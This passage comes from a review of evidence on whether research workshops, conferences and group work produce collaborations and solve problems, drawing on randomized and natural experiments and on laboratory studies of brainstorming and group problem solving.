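| Topics | 6.75 | 6.18 |
| Distance between topics (unweighted) | 0.417 | 0.461 |
| Citations by 2013 | 82.7 | 42.9 |
| Share among the most cited 5% | 12.7% | 5.9% |

The centers' papers covered slightly more topics than the comparison papers and balanced them more evenly, but the topics were more closely related. The two sets were nearly equal on measures that combine all three properties. Working groups seem to join neighboring subjects, so funders should not expect this format to produce surprising connections between distant fields.

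The difference in citations is much larger. Hackett and colleagues estimated that synthesis-center papers received about two thirds more citations than papers from elsewhere, after controlling for the numbers of authors, institutions and references, and for topic, year and journal influence. Greater variety can't explain the difference, because papers with more varied topics received fewer citations. The researchers suggest that the groups have some unmeasured quality, such as the trust that builds up in face-to-face meetings.

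The authors' reputations are another possible explanation, and the comparison doesn't control for them. In the Canadian data, working groups seem to recruit people whose papers already attract more citations than average. In the same data, papers that combine existing work got more citations than papers reporting new data, whoever wrote them, and over 97% of working-group papers combined existing work. Working-group papers still got more citations than others of the same type, but the statistical evidence for this was much weaker (p = 0.03).

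Some of these papers propose new frameworks or concepts, which makes them relevant to open conceptual problems. The Canadian researchers classified them separately, as conceptual synthesis, and these papers also attracted more citations than primary research. A working group can therefore write a conceptual paper that others notice, but none of the data measure whether the concepts turned out to be right or useful.

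### The Keck Futures Initiative

The US National Academies instead tried to keep work going after a single meeting by funding it. Their Keck Futures Initiative, supported by $40 million from the W. M. Keck Foundation, began holding three-day conferences in 2003 for fewer than 150 people from different fields. Participants worked in groups of eight to ten and could then compete for grants of $25,000 to $100,000 to pursue an idea from the conference. In later years, people could leave their assigned group midway and form a new one.

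The National Research Council's *Collaborations of Consequence* (2018) reports that within three months of a conference, nearly 75% of participants had interacted with someone they hadn't known before. The program made 202 grants worth $14.6 million in total, and the National Research Council counts 205 publications, about one per grant, and $158 million in further funding that the recipients won. The further funding may not be a result of the program, because the recipients had already beaten others to a place at the conference and then to a grant, so they were probably good at winning money before they came.

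The evaluators did compare some papers with a benchmark. For the conference on smart prosthetics, they searched for publications from all 14 funded projects in December 2011, about two years after the projects ended, and found 14 articles from only seven of them. Each article got an integration score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for references from fields further apart. The average was 0.69. Random samples of papers had scored 0.60 in neuroscience and 0.69 in biomedical engineering, and the evaluators concluded that the grantees' integration "may not be exceptional".

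This comparison accounts for the field, but not for what the same people wrote before the conference. Surveys had found every year that applicants were already inclined towards interdisciplinary work, so even a high score would not have shown that the conference caused it. The benchmark was also demanding, because *How interdisciplinary is a given body of research?* (Porter, Roessner and Heberger, 2008) tested the scores on researchers from 22 subjects and found a surprisingly high level of interdisciplinarity in all of them.

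Expert reviewers didn't always agree with the score. One project on touch sensors for robotic hands produced two papers that scored 0.74 and 0.84, well above average. The reviewers didn't consider the project especially integrative, but they rated it highly for creativity and likely scientific impact. Counting the fields in a paper's reference list seems to be a poor substitute for judging its idea.

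In 2008 a review panel decided that a control group would be hard to find and a quasi-experiment would be cumbersome and costly, so it suggested collecting more participants' stories instead. Yet the program surveyed its applicants every year, so it knew whom it had turned away, and it also had the names of conference attendees who had failed to win a grant. Comparing the best unsuccessful grant applicants with the weakest winners would have cost little more than the publication counts.

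In one of the stories, though, John Cumbers gives a plausible account of what the program changed. He founded a company that organizes synthetic biology conferences after attending a Keck conference in 2009. He thinks he was already heading that way, but says the grant's prestige attracted well-known speakers and "accelerated everything we were working on".

### How many meetings

Specht and Crowston studied 22 groups, with 389 members and 157 papers, from two synthesis centers and a data project called DataONE. A group's age was among the strongest predictors of its output. A group one standard deviation older than average had published about 2.3 times as many papers, after allowing for its center and number of disciplines. Older groups have usually met more often, but they have also had longer to write and get through peer review, and 22 groups are too few to separate the two effects. The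 sample also leaves out groups that didn't answer the survey, and those groups tended to have no output.

Members of older groups were less satisfied, though members of groups with more papers were more satisfied. Attendance also fell over repeated meetings. It stayed above 80% in groups that met only twice, but was mostly between 60% and 80% across the whole range of two to ten meetings. A group of 12 might therefore have only eight people at its later meetings, and some of them will need to catch up on what they missed.

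Together, the results favor planning at least three meetings for problems that require combining a lot of data. They don't show that three meetings are better than two, because no center has assigned groups to different numbers of meetings. They also don't separate the benefit of meeting from the benefit of having a deadline. A monthly video call might provide a deadline for much less money.

The uneven output suggests giving more groups a first meeting and continuing only the most promising. Suppose a center can pay for 60 meetings. If it gives 20 groups three meetings each and half of all groups are productive, it gets ten productive groups. It could instead give 30 groups one meeting each and choose 15 to hold two more. All 15 would be productive if the center judged perfectly, but only seven or eight if it chose at random. The second plan does better only if more than two thirds of the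 groups the center keeps are productive.

Most groups have nothing to show after a single meeting. Hackathon teams that worked hardest in the first days were more likely to stop later, so a busy first meeting is an unreliable sign of whether a group will continue. A center would do better to wait a few months and check whether members have done the tasks they took home.

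## Randomised and natural experiments on scientific meetings

Choosing participants by lottery can rule out the possibility that working groups recruit people whose careers are already taking off, which comparing ecologists with their own earlier records could not. Suppose an institute has 25 workshop places and 100 applicants. If the organizers reject the 50 weakest applicants and draw lots among the rest, the 25 who get in and the 25 who don't will be about equally productive and keen. Any later difference between the two groups must come from the workshop or from luck in the draw, and luck matters less as the numbers grow.

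An accidental cancellation can serve the same purpose as a lottery. When a storm cancels a conference two days before it opens, the organizers have already chosen the speakers and the speakers have already decided to go. The storm is unrelated to the speakers' prospects, so researchers can compare them with speakers whose conference went ahead. This requires more assumptions than a lottery, because the comparison group went to a different meeting or in a different year.

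Institutes rarely assign workshop places at random, so most experiments have tested smaller changes, such as who shares a room with whom at an event that everyone attends.

### Ninety minutes in the same room

In November 2011 Harvard invited its life scientists to compete for up to 15 grants of $50,000 to use advanced medical imaging on clinical problems. Such work usually takes one person who understands the scanners and another who understands the disease. Applicants had to attend one of three evening symposia. In *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues used these symposia to test how much a single meeting matters.

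The researchers randomly assigned 402 participants to one of three nights and one of four rooms, avoiding dates that people couldn't attend. Each room held 28 to 43 people, each with a poster about their idea. Half the room stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details from all three nights, so people who had been in different rooms could look each other up. Applications were due about five weeks later and needed at least two people.

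The researchers then looked at every pair of people who had come on the same night. Of the 6,702 pairs who had shared a room, 19 applied together, or 0.28%. Of the 19,962 pairs who had been in different rooms, 33 applied together, or a little over 0.16%. The difference of 0.12 percentage points is one extra joint application for every 830 pairs. A room of 28 people, the size of an AIM workshop, contains 378 pairs, so a session like this would add about half a joint application.

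Across all 12 rooms, Boudreau and colleagues would have expected 11 same-room pairs to apply together by chance, so the sessions added about eight pairs. The 402 participants spent a total of about 600 hours in those rooms, or 75 hours for each extra pair. An AIM workshop keeps its participants together for a week, so it should have a larger effect, but nobody knows whether the twentieth session adds as much as the first.

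The estimate is also very uncertain. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112% for the increase, but its main result is significant only at the 10% level, so the interval should include zero. The paper's standard error implies a 95% interval from a fall of about 10% to a rise of about 160%.

The percentages in the paper also make it possible to work out where the extra pairs came from:

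| | Applied together after sharing a room | Applied together after being in different rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in the same clinical area | 11 of about 824 (1.3%) | 9 of about 2,375 (0.4%) |
| Pairs in different clinical areas | 8 of about 5,878 (0.14%) | 24 of about 17,587 (0.14%) |

Sharing a room helped only pairs who already worked in the same area, such as two neurologists. Pairs of one imaging expert and one clinician, whom the grant program most wanted to bring together, didn't benefit more than other pairs. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that people in the same area could turn a conversation into a plan more easily, and that doctors find it hard to switch areas.

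The comparison could understate the symposium's value, since people in different rooms could still talk during a 15-minute break and read the booklet. But the researchers found no significant effect of merely attending on the same night, so the understatement is probably small. The comparison could also overstate the value because, as a reviewer of an earlier draft noted on the World Bank's blog, someone who finds a partner in the room may give up a different partner elsewhere. About a quarter of the pairs shared a room, so chance would have put 13 of the 52 joint applications there. If all 52 would have happened in some form, and sharing a room only changed who was on them, the sessions moved six partnerships into the rooms and created none. Boudreau and colleagues think such competition between partners was very slight, because collaborations were rare and people could join as many applications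 as they liked.

Only one result from that spring bears on the quality of the ideas. In the first round of review, which was blind, reviewers gave applications from same-room pairs about the same scores as the others. Meeting in the room seems to have produced a few more proposals of ordinary quality. Such events also take up people's time, and Boudreau and colleagues remain "agnostic" about whether the events make science more productive.

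### What the same scientists published over six years

A joint application is only the beginning of a collaboration, so Lane, Ganguli and colleagues (2020) followed up in *Engineering serendipity* by counting what 306 of the participants published from 2013 to 2018. At the symposium, these participants had worn electronic badges that recorded when two of them faced each other at close range for at least a minute.

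By the paper's figures, sharing a room raised the chance that two people talked from about 4% to about 17%. Roughly five in six pairs who shared a room for the evening had no one-minute conversation that the badges picked up.

On average, sharing a room had no detectable effect on how many papers two people later wrote together, how often they cited each other, or how many research topics they picked up from each other. The average pair wrote only 0.03 joint papers in six years, so even a large relative change would be hard to detect.

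Lane and colleagues also used the random room assignments to estimate the effect of talking. Comparing pairs who had talked with pairs who hadn't would have brought back the selection effect, because friends and people with shared interests look for each other. If sharing a room raised the chance of talking by 13 percentage points and led to 0.013 extra joint papers per pair, then talking led to 0.013 ÷ 0.13 = 0.1 extra joint papers per pair. This estimate is valid only if sharing a room affects later papers only through conversation.

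The estimates differed greatly by how similar the two people's clinical areas were:

| Overlap between the two clinical areas | Share of pairs | Estimated effect of talking on joint papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.5% | Close to zero |
| Partial | 1.9% | +1.2 (interval −0.2 to +2.6) |
| Complete | 12.6% | −1.0 (interval −1.7 to −0.2) |

Two people partially overlapped when one had an idea that spanned two areas, such as neurology and endocrinology, and the other worked in one of them. Lane and colleagues conclude that a chance meeting works best between people who have something in common but not too much. That may be true, but the evidence is thin. About 300 pairs partially overlapped, and about 80 of them would have shared a room. If those 80 talked as often as other pairs, the gain of 1.2 papers is based on about 14 conversations.

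The estimated size of the loss for people in the same area is hard to believe. The same kind of model estimates that same-area pairs who talked later cited each other −2.2 times on average, which is impossible. There could still be some loss. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists in the same field compete for priority and funding, and may avoid citing a rival's work after learning how close it is to their own.

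This also seems to contradict the first result, since all the extra joint applications came from same-area pairs. Lane and colleagues argue that a common background helps people start a project before a deadline, but that over several years people do better with a partner who knows different things. Same-room pairs submitted only 19 joint applications, and a few prolific partnerships contributed to the paper counts, so chance could explain the reversal just as well.

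The meeting seemed to influence what people worked on. Among joint papers, 21% of those by same-room pairs appeared in advanced imaging journals, compared with 6% of those by other pairs. Talking about imaging for an evening may have made two people more likely to use it together, even though same-room pairs wrote no more papers than other pairs.

### A five-day workshop with a control group

*A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* (Hawk, Murphy and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of Innovation Labs, which are much like research workshops. Each lab brings 25 to 30 people from different fields together for five days to form teams and write research proposals. A British research council and a facilitation company, KnowInnovation, developed the format in 2003, and NASA and US health and science agencies have since used it. The trial randomly assigned places for early-career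 medical researchers at two labs, one in 2017 on opioid misuse and the other in 2018 on making healthy habits last.

The researchers excluded unsuitable applicants, divided the remaining 95 into two groups matched on field, degree, age and other traits, and randomly chose which group would attend. For the first two days of each lab, participants got to know one another and collected questions and ideas. On the third day they presented possible projects on one-page posters and formed teams. They spent the last two days writing proposals, with repeated feedback from other participants and senior mentors. The facilitators told people to change teams freely at first, much as people at AIM can change problems every afternoon.

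The labs were a success by the standards of most program reports. The 43 attendees formed 12 teams, seven of which applied for and received small grants to continue. On the last day, 77% of survey respondents agreed that the lab had created new collaborations across fields. A year later, the average answer to that question had fallen to just below "mildly agree".

Hawk and colleagues counted each person's different co-authors in a medical database for 18 months before and 18 months after the lab, leaving out the three months on either side of it. The number rose about as much in the control group, who had not attended, as it did among participants. The two groups also gave similar answers about their readiness to collaborate, but nearly everyone had scored close to the maximum at the start, which left little room for improvement.

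Lab participants reported submitting more grant proposals over the following year (p = 0.04), but that result depends on counting people who didn't report as having submitted none, and more of those people were in the control group. Among the 54 people who answered every time, lab participants averaged 3.4 proposals and control participants 2.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trial could have missed a real benefit. It was large enough to detect only medium-sized effects, and 21 months is short compared with the three to six years that AIM's prizewinning papers took. The total number of co-authors also would not change if someone wrote a paper with a lab teammate instead of a colleague down the hall, even though this was the kind of collaboration the lab wanted. Counting joint papers between teammates would have captured this, but would have required a comparison with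 pairs in the control group, who had no reason to meet.

Even so, this is the closest test of a workshop week, and it found no clear lasting effect. Its trouble recruiting participants may also help explain why such trials are rare. More than half of the people who began an application stopped at the consent form, which explained that the researchers would choose participants at random. Hawk and colleagues suspect that the random selection put them off.

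### Two days of mentoring for economists

CeMENT, a shorter event, has shown stronger effects. It is a two-day mentoring workshop that a committee of the American Economic Association has run for women who are assistant professors of economics. Participants meet in small groups with senior economists from their own field, discuss one another's papers, and get advice on publishing, grants and tenure. The workshop had more applicants than places, so the organizers chose participants by lot and tracked the careers of those who were not chosen.

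Francine Blau, Janet Currie, Rachel Croson and Donna Ginther published interim results in 2010. Five years after the 2004 workshop, participants averaged about three more publications than the control group and 0.4 more grants from the main federal science and health agencies. They were also 25 percentage points more likely to have a paper in a top journal. In 2020 the same economists reported on later cohorts as well. The women who had won a place were more likely to have stayed in academia and to have tenure at one of the world's top 30 or 50 economics departments.

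The five-year figures come from a single small cohort, but the later results point the same way, so two days can evidently change a career. The effect probably comes from advice, confidence and continuing contact with the group, since CeMENT participants don't spend the two days working on a joint problem. Top journals publish a limited number of papers, so some of the participants' extra papers may displace other people's.

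Several differences between CeMENT and the Innovation Labs could explain their contrasting results. CeMENT's mentors came from the participants' own field and could improve existing papers, while the labs asked people to start something new with strangers from other disciplines. The CeMENT trial also measured outcomes after five years or more. It might have found no effect either if it had stopped after 21 months and counted co-authors.

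### The conference that a hurricane cancelled

In late August 2012, the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to start, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The meeting usually draws about 3,000 academics from more than 700 institutions. In *Lost in the Storm*, Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018) used the cancellation to measure what such a meeting contributes.

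Publishing habits change over time, so the researchers couldn't simply compare people due to attend the cancelled 2012 meeting with people who had attended in earlier years. They also followed people at the Midwest Political Science Association's meeting, which took place every year, using a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that 15% of people at the earlier meetings later wrote a paper with another attendee, but only 12% of those due to attend in 2012 did, while the share at the Midwest meeting fell from 14% to 13% over the same years. The general trend would then account for one point of the three-point fall, and the cancellation for the other two. The method assumes that, without the storm, the two conferences would have followed the same trend.

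Using data on 17,467 academics, Campos and colleagues found that the cancellation reduced a person's chance of writing a paper with another attendee by 16%. An earlier version of the research drew attention for a figure of 18%, which measured the increase from attending. Times Higher Education's *Lost in the storm* (2017) reported that attending raised the chance from 13.2% to 15.6%. Measured as a decrease from the higher number, that gap is about 15%, close to the later estimate.

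The earlier version also estimated that the people due to attend in 2012 would have published 624 joint papers without the storm, but they published only 548, a shortfall of 76. They may have written other papers alone or with other partners instead, so the total loss to political science was probably smaller than 76 papers.

The meeting was to last four days, so 3,000 people would have spent about 12,000 working days there, or about 32 person-weeks for each joint paper. That is three times the 10.4 person-weeks of attendance per linked paper at AIM's workshops. But the AIM figure includes papers that people would have written anyway, while the storm estimate includes only papers that depended on the meeting. If two thirds of AIM's linked papers would have been written without the workshops, attendance per additional paper would be about the same in both cases.

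Conference speakers often finish a paper because they have to present it, and this deadline could explain some of the benefit of any meeting. But the storm cancelled this conference after people had prepared their talks, so the deadline had already had most of its effect. The missing collaborations must therefore have depended largely on the meeting itself.

According to Times Higher Education, the losses were greatest among people from distant institutions and people doing closely related research. This fits the Harvard sessions, where the extra joint applications came from people in the same clinical area. People who work on similar topics at distant institutions seem to gain most from meeting in person, probably because they already have a reason to collaborate and lack only an opportunity. A workshop on a narrow area of mathematics brings such people together.

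Campos and colleagues also found that collaborations among people who had met at a conference led to more successful publications, especially when the team was new or its members worked in different places. In the earlier version of the paper, joint papers by people due to attend the cancelled meeting were 9 percentage points less likely to appear in a top journal. Journal rank is an imperfect measure of quality, but these findings are better evidence than the Harvard sessions that meeting people can improve the quality of research as well as increase the amount.

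A companion study, *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2018), used 29,142 articles and the same cancellation to estimate that presenting an article at the conference raised its chance of being cited within four years by five percentage points. Some of this increase comes from talks making people aware of papers that already exist. If people cite those papers in place of others, the field as a whole gains little. This publicity matters less for a research workshop, since the participants come to work on things nobody has written yet.

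### Assigned groups at Scialog

The Scialog meetings are a much better model for a workshop than a conference of 3,000 people. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a US foundation, has run them since 2010. At each meeting, about 50 to 60 scientists, mostly early in their careers, spend three days on a topic such as energy storage. An algorithm assigns them to discussion groups of about ten and to smaller groups of three or four. At the end they form teams of two to four and apply for seed money, which 17% to 33% of the teams receive.

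The algorithm that assigns people to groups considers their interests and whether they already know each other, so the assignment isn't random. But it generates many acceptable timetables, and the organizers use only one. Researchers can therefore compare pairs who met under the real timetable with pairs who would have met under an unused one. If the pairs who met form teams more often, meeting in the group probably caused the difference. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) cites earlier studies of this kind as strong evidence that time together in assigned groups causes pairs to form teams.

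Their own study asks about teams of three. They used the first meeting of each of four Scialog series, so that few participants would know each other from earlier years. Of nearly 114,000 possible trios, 52 formed a team. Zajdela and Landry measured contact by dividing the minutes a group spent together by the number of people in it, so that half an hour in a group of three counts the same as an hour and a half in a group of nine. Ten such adjusted minutes changed the odds of a team as follows:

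| How the three people had met in assigned groups | Odds of forming a team multiplied by |
| --- | --- |
| All three in one group | 22 |
| Each pair met, but never all three together | 13 |
| Two of the three pairs met | 7 |
| One pair met | 2.4 |

These multiples start from a very low base. According to the model, three people who never shared a group had about one chance in 20,000 of forming a team. Half an hour together as a trio raised that to about one in 900. A meeting contains tens of thousands of possible trios, so organizers can increase the number of new teams even though they can't predict which ones will form.

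Zajdela and Landry note that these results aren't causal, because they didn't repeat the comparison with unused timetables for trios. The algorithm may have put together people who were already a good match. They also assumed that contact is more intense in smaller groups, so their results can't be used to show how much better a group of three is than a group of nine. But the finding that all three people need to have talked together, and not just in pairs, makes sense for research, because three people who have heard one another react to an idea know more about whether they can work together than three who have only met in pairs.

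Scialog's teams form under unusual conditions, because participants know they must propose something by the end of the third day and that a good proposal may win money. Many would probably find a partner whatever the timetable, and the assigned groups mainly affect whom they choose. Forming a team of three to apply for a grant is also much easier than staying together for two years to work on a hard problem.

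### Meeting online

The pandemic forced Scialog online in 2020. *Face-to-face or face-to-screen* (2024), by Emma Zajdela, Daniel Abrams and colleagues, compares five virtual and four in-person meetings held from 2015 to 2021, with 573 participants and more than 12,000 pairs of participants. Time together in an assigned group had a similar effect on team formation in both formats. But virtual meetings were only about half as good at building a community, according to RCSA, the foundation that runs Scialog. Participants got to know a larger share of the others at in-person meetings.

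Assigned discussions mattered more for forming teams online, while informal contact mattered more in person, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Study Reveals Why In-Person Conferences Still Matter in a Virtual World*. People staying at a hotel meet at meals, whereas online participants can leave as soon as a session ends. The organizers tried to hold a virtual happy hour, with mixed success, because participants were tired after a day of video calls. About 80% of participants submitted a proposal after the online meetings, compared with 88% after the in-person ones.

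Meetings were not randomly assigned to be online, and the online ones differed in other ways. They lasted two days instead of three, gave people an extra week to write proposals, and took place during an exhausting pandemic. Several of the foundation's staff co-authored the comparison. The shorter meetings and exhaustion would make virtual meetings look worse, so the similar effect of assigned groups is probably real. The result on community is less certain because isolation during the pandemic could explain part of it.

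This may help explain why AIM's staff judged their virtual workshops less effective than in-person ones. The structured part of a workshop seems to work fairly well online, unlike the rest of the day. An online workshop should therefore spend more of its time in small assigned groups. Organizers who want participants to get to know everyone, not just their own team, still have good reason to meet in person.

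The evidence from Scialog concerns who teams up, not what they achieve. Evidence on idea quality is only indirect. A commentary in Nature (2022) describes laboratory and field experiments in which people collaborating online chose ideas as good as those chosen in person. *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact* (2025), a much larger study, seems to point the other way. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues examined 1.6 million preprints and found that after the pandemic began, researchers worked with more distant partners and their new papers received fewer citations in the first year. They suggest that the loss of spontaneous meetings reduced the quality of research.

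That conclusion goes beyond the data. Remote work reached every field at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group of scientists to compare against. School and laboratory closures and a rush into new topics could also have reduced citations. Collaboration between institutions rose most clearly after 2021, when in-person meetings were already returning. The Scialog comparison is much smaller but more useful to an organizer, because it records who talked to whom.

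### Why no experiment has tested a hard problem

These experiments measured joint applications, co-authors, papers, citations and careers. None measured whether anybody solved a hard problem, mostly because a workshop yields too little data on that outcome. A single evening at Harvard produced thousands of pairs of participants to compare, while a workshop on a hard problem produces one result, usually that the problem is still unsolved.

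Suppose that 5% of the problems AIM considers for workshops would be solved within five years without one, and that a workshop doubles this to 10%. To have a good chance of detecting even this large an effect, researchers would need about 430 problems that got a workshop and 430 similar ones that didn't. AIM usually accepts about 20 workshops a year, so running enough of them would take more than 20 years, and the last results would come five years later. A smaller effect would take far longer to detect.

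An experiment that measured progress instead of complete solutions would need fewer problems. AIM rejects most of the proposals it receives, so it could choose by lottery among those near the cutoff. Some years later, experts who didn't know which groups had met could read what each group had written on its problem and score its progress. The Harvard reviewers similarly scored applications without names. The experts would disagree more about open conceptual problems, but their scores would still be better evidence than the number of papers.

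The organizers could also give some unsuccessful applicants a paid week to work alone on their problem, to separate the effect of colleagues from that of free time.

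## Group work against solo work in theory and in the laboratory

Psychologists compare people who work on a problem together with the same number who work alone, which no institute has done with its workshops. Their problems are mostly puzzles that take minutes, so it takes some theory to apply the results to a research workshop. Four simple models cover most of the ways colleagues can help or hinder a person's work. A group makes more attempts than one person and can combine what its members know, but it loses time and variety when they talk, and it can't speed up work in which each step depends on the one before. The examples from research use illustrative numbers because nobody has measured the real ones.

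### More attempts at once

In 1932 the psychologist Marjorie Shaw gave three puzzles to a class of students, 21 of whom worked alone and 20 in groups of four. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of three discs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The other two were about crossing a river in a small boat. The five groups succeeded in 8 of their 15 attempts and the individuals in 5 of their 63.

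Shaw thought the groups did better because their members interacted. In *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, Lorge and Solomon (1955) tested the simpler explanation that a group solves a puzzle whenever at least one member could have solved it alone. If each person succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *n* people succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

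| Puzzle | Solved by individuals | Predicted for groups of four | Solved by groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three jealous husbands and their wives cross a river | 3 of 21 | 46% | 3 of 5 |
| Missionaries and cannibals cross a river | 0 of 21 | 0% | 3 of 5 |
| Tower of Hanoi | 2 of 21 | 33% | 2 of 5 |

Lorge and Solomon could reject this explanation only for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, and even there the evidence is weak. If one student in ten could solve the puzzle, all 21 individuals would fail about one time in nine, and about a third of the groups would succeed.

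Suppose a mathematician has a 2% chance of solving a research problem in a week of full-time work. The chance that at least one of 28 people at a week-long workshop solves it is 1 − 0.98^28, or 43%. One mathematician who works on it for 28 weeks has the same chance if every week is a fresh attempt, so the workshop saves about half a year but no labor.

Weeks of research are seldom fresh attempts, though. People learn as they go, which favors the solo worker, and they get stuck on approaches that can't work, which favors the group. Either effect can easily outweigh the other:

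| Illustrative chance of success per week | 28 people for one week | One person for 28 weeks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 2% | 43% | 43% |
| 1% in a person's first ten weeks, then 4% | 25% | 57% |
| 10% for the one person in five with a workable approach, zero for the rest | 43% | 19% |

In the last row the group wins even though its members don't communicate, because some of them will probably have a workable approach. It loses that advantage if all 28 think alike, because then either everyone has a workable approach or nobody does, and the group's chance falls to the same 19%. This may be part of the reason all 650 ideas that Claude tried on the Riemann hypothesis failed, since they came from a single model. An organizer who invites only former students of one professor takes the same risk.

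### Groups against their best member

If a group only pooled its members' attempts, it would do as well as the best of the same number of people working alone. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues tested whether groups do better than that in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006). Ten letters stood for ten numbers in a secret code. On each trial, the players proposed an equation in letters, learned the answer in letters, guessed part of the code and learned whether they were right.

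Groups of three, four and five cracked the code in fewer trials than the best of the same number of people working alone. They also proposed more complex equations, which can reveal more of the code at once. So talking helped in a way that pooling separate attempts can't explain. The three group sizes did equally well, but Scientific American reported that pairs did no better than two people working separately. In *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two*, Wiley and Jensen (2006) likewise found that groups of three beat the best individuals at another kind of puzzle in which letters stand for digits.

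Counting trials favors the groups, because three people who discuss an equation for several minutes may use more labor than one person who guesses quickly. The puzzles also suit groups unusually well, because when one member works out that a letter must be 7, the others can immediately check the reasoning.

Groups did less well in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, an earlier experiment in which people had to infer a rule from evidence, and only matched the best individuals. With more evidence and more disagreement among members, they increasingly settled on hypotheses of their own making, very few of which were correct. A workshop on an open conceptual problem is closer to this experiment, because participants can't easily check a proposed definition, and a compromise between two definitions may be worse than either.

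### Knowledge in different heads

A group can also solve a problem that none of its members could solve alone, if they know different parts of the answer. Lorge and Solomon's second model describes a puzzle with two stages. Suppose that 15% of people can do both stages, 15% only the first, 15% only the second, and 55% neither. A group of four fails only if nobody can do the first stage (0.7^4, or 24%) or nobody can do the second (also 24%). Both figures include the 9% of groups (0.55^4) in which nobody can do either stage, so the chance of failure is 24 + 24 − 9 = 39%. The chance of success is 61%, compared with 48% if the group needed one person who could do both stages.

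This is very close to the 60% of Shaw's groups that got the jealous husbands across the river. But Lorge and Solomon chose the shares to fit the result, so the match shows only that the explanation is possible. Shaw's record of wrong moves gives a slightly better test. Of the 21 individuals, 13 got the first move wrong, while none of the five groups did. If 8 people in 21 can find the first move, 85% of groups of four will include at least one of them, and all five groups will do so 45% of the time. The groups' perfect record on the first move can therefore be explained without any benefit from discussion beyond members accepting a correct suggestion.

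The advantage can be much larger for research. Suppose that a proof needs two ideas and that 10% of the specialists in the field know each one, independently of the other. A workshop of 28 people has a (1 − 0.9^28)^2, or 90%, chance of including both ideas. The chance that at least one of the 28 knows both is 1 − 0.99^28, or 25%. If the proof needs three such ideas, the chances are 85% and 3%. This is the strongest argument for bringing people together, and Buzzard made it for the workshop on Lean and differential equations.

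But a member who knows an idea must also mention it when it is useful. If each person who knows one of the two ideas has a one-in-four chance of bringing it up, the workshop's chance falls from 90% to 26%, about the same as for 28 people working separately. Specialists often can't tell which of the hundreds of facts they know matters to somebody else's problem. AIM's morning talks probably help by presenting some of those facts to everyone.

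Narrow workshops gain less from combining knowledge because the participants have read the same papers. However, in the experiments on scientific meetings, people in closely related areas were the most likely to start a project together. Organizers therefore have to choose between inviting people who can easily work together and inviting people who know different things.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) cites a study of patents by Singh and Fleming, who found that inventors who collaborate produce fewer poor inventions and more very good ones than those who work alone, judging by citations. But patents don't show how much labor went into each invention. Three inventors working together for a year should do better than one working for a year, so a fair comparison would give the lone inventor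 three years.

### Taking turns

In 1957 the advertising executive Alex Osborn claimed that the average person thinks of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. In his method, brainstorming, people produce as many ideas as they can, however wild, without criticizing any. In 1958 Taylor, Berry and Block compared groups of four with "nominal groups", in which they pooled the ideas of four people who had worked alone and counted repeated ideas once. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many ideas. Diehl and Stroebe counted 22 such experiments in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (1987). Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with pairs, found no difference.

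Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause, starting with laziness, since group members know that nobody will count their individual ideas. In an experiment with 48 schoolboys, they told some that the researchers would assess each person and others that they would assess only the total. Individual assessment helped, but even with it the real groups produced 32 ideas and the nominal groups 84. Outside raters judged 3 of the real groups' ideas good, compared with 13 from the nominal groups. Fear of criticism also mattered less than expected. People produced far fewer ideas when they thought that judges were listening behind a mirror, but the gap between real and nominal groups remained whether or not they thought so.

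The last experiment found the main cause. Sixty students had 15 minutes to suggest ways to reduce unemployment. Some sat alone in separate rooms, each with a microphone and lights that showed when another group member was speaking.

| Condition | Ideas per four people |
| --- | --- |
| Real group around a table | 56 |
| Separate rooms, speak only when nobody else is speaking, hear the others | 38 |
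| Separate rooms, speak only when nobody else is speaking, can't hear the others | 46 |
| Separate rooms, lights on, speak at any time | 103 |
| Alone, no lights | 106 |

Waiting for a turn cut output by about half, even for people who couldn't hear a word the others said. Each row averages only three groups, but the gap is very large. The students didn't run out of speaking time, because talk filled only 73% of the session in the real groups. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx proposed that a delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one.

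When people take turns speaking, each person gets less time as the group grows. At AIM's problem session, 28 people share about three hours, or about six and a half minutes each. Contributors to a Polymath thread avoided this problem because they could all write at once.

AIM's staff tried having people think up or write up problems separately, but preferred open discussion. They and the laboratory researchers may both be right, because a suggestion about unemployment needs no work from the rest of the group, while a mathematical problem improves when someone points out that the first case is trivial. But the staff judged by impression, and impressions of group work are unreliable. Stroebe and Diehl's review concluded that even the best remedies for turn-taking only help people do as well as they would alone. It attributed the lasting popularity of group discussion to an illusion that groups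 are effective. That illusion is a further reason to discount surveys in which participants praise an event on its last day.

### Thinking alone first

Girotra and colleagues argued that brainstorming research had measured the wrong thing, because most organizations would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 terrible ones than 100 decent ones. The same is true in mathematics. The researchers asked 44 students on a product design course to invent products for students. Each student took part in two sessions. In one, groups of four worked together for 30 minutes. In the other, they worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. A panel of 41 business students then rated each idea's commercial value from 1 to 10.

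| | Alone first | Together throughout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ideas per group | 28 | 12 |
| Average rating of all ideas | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Average rating of the five best ideas | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Average rating of the five ideas the group chose | 4.6 | 4.8 |

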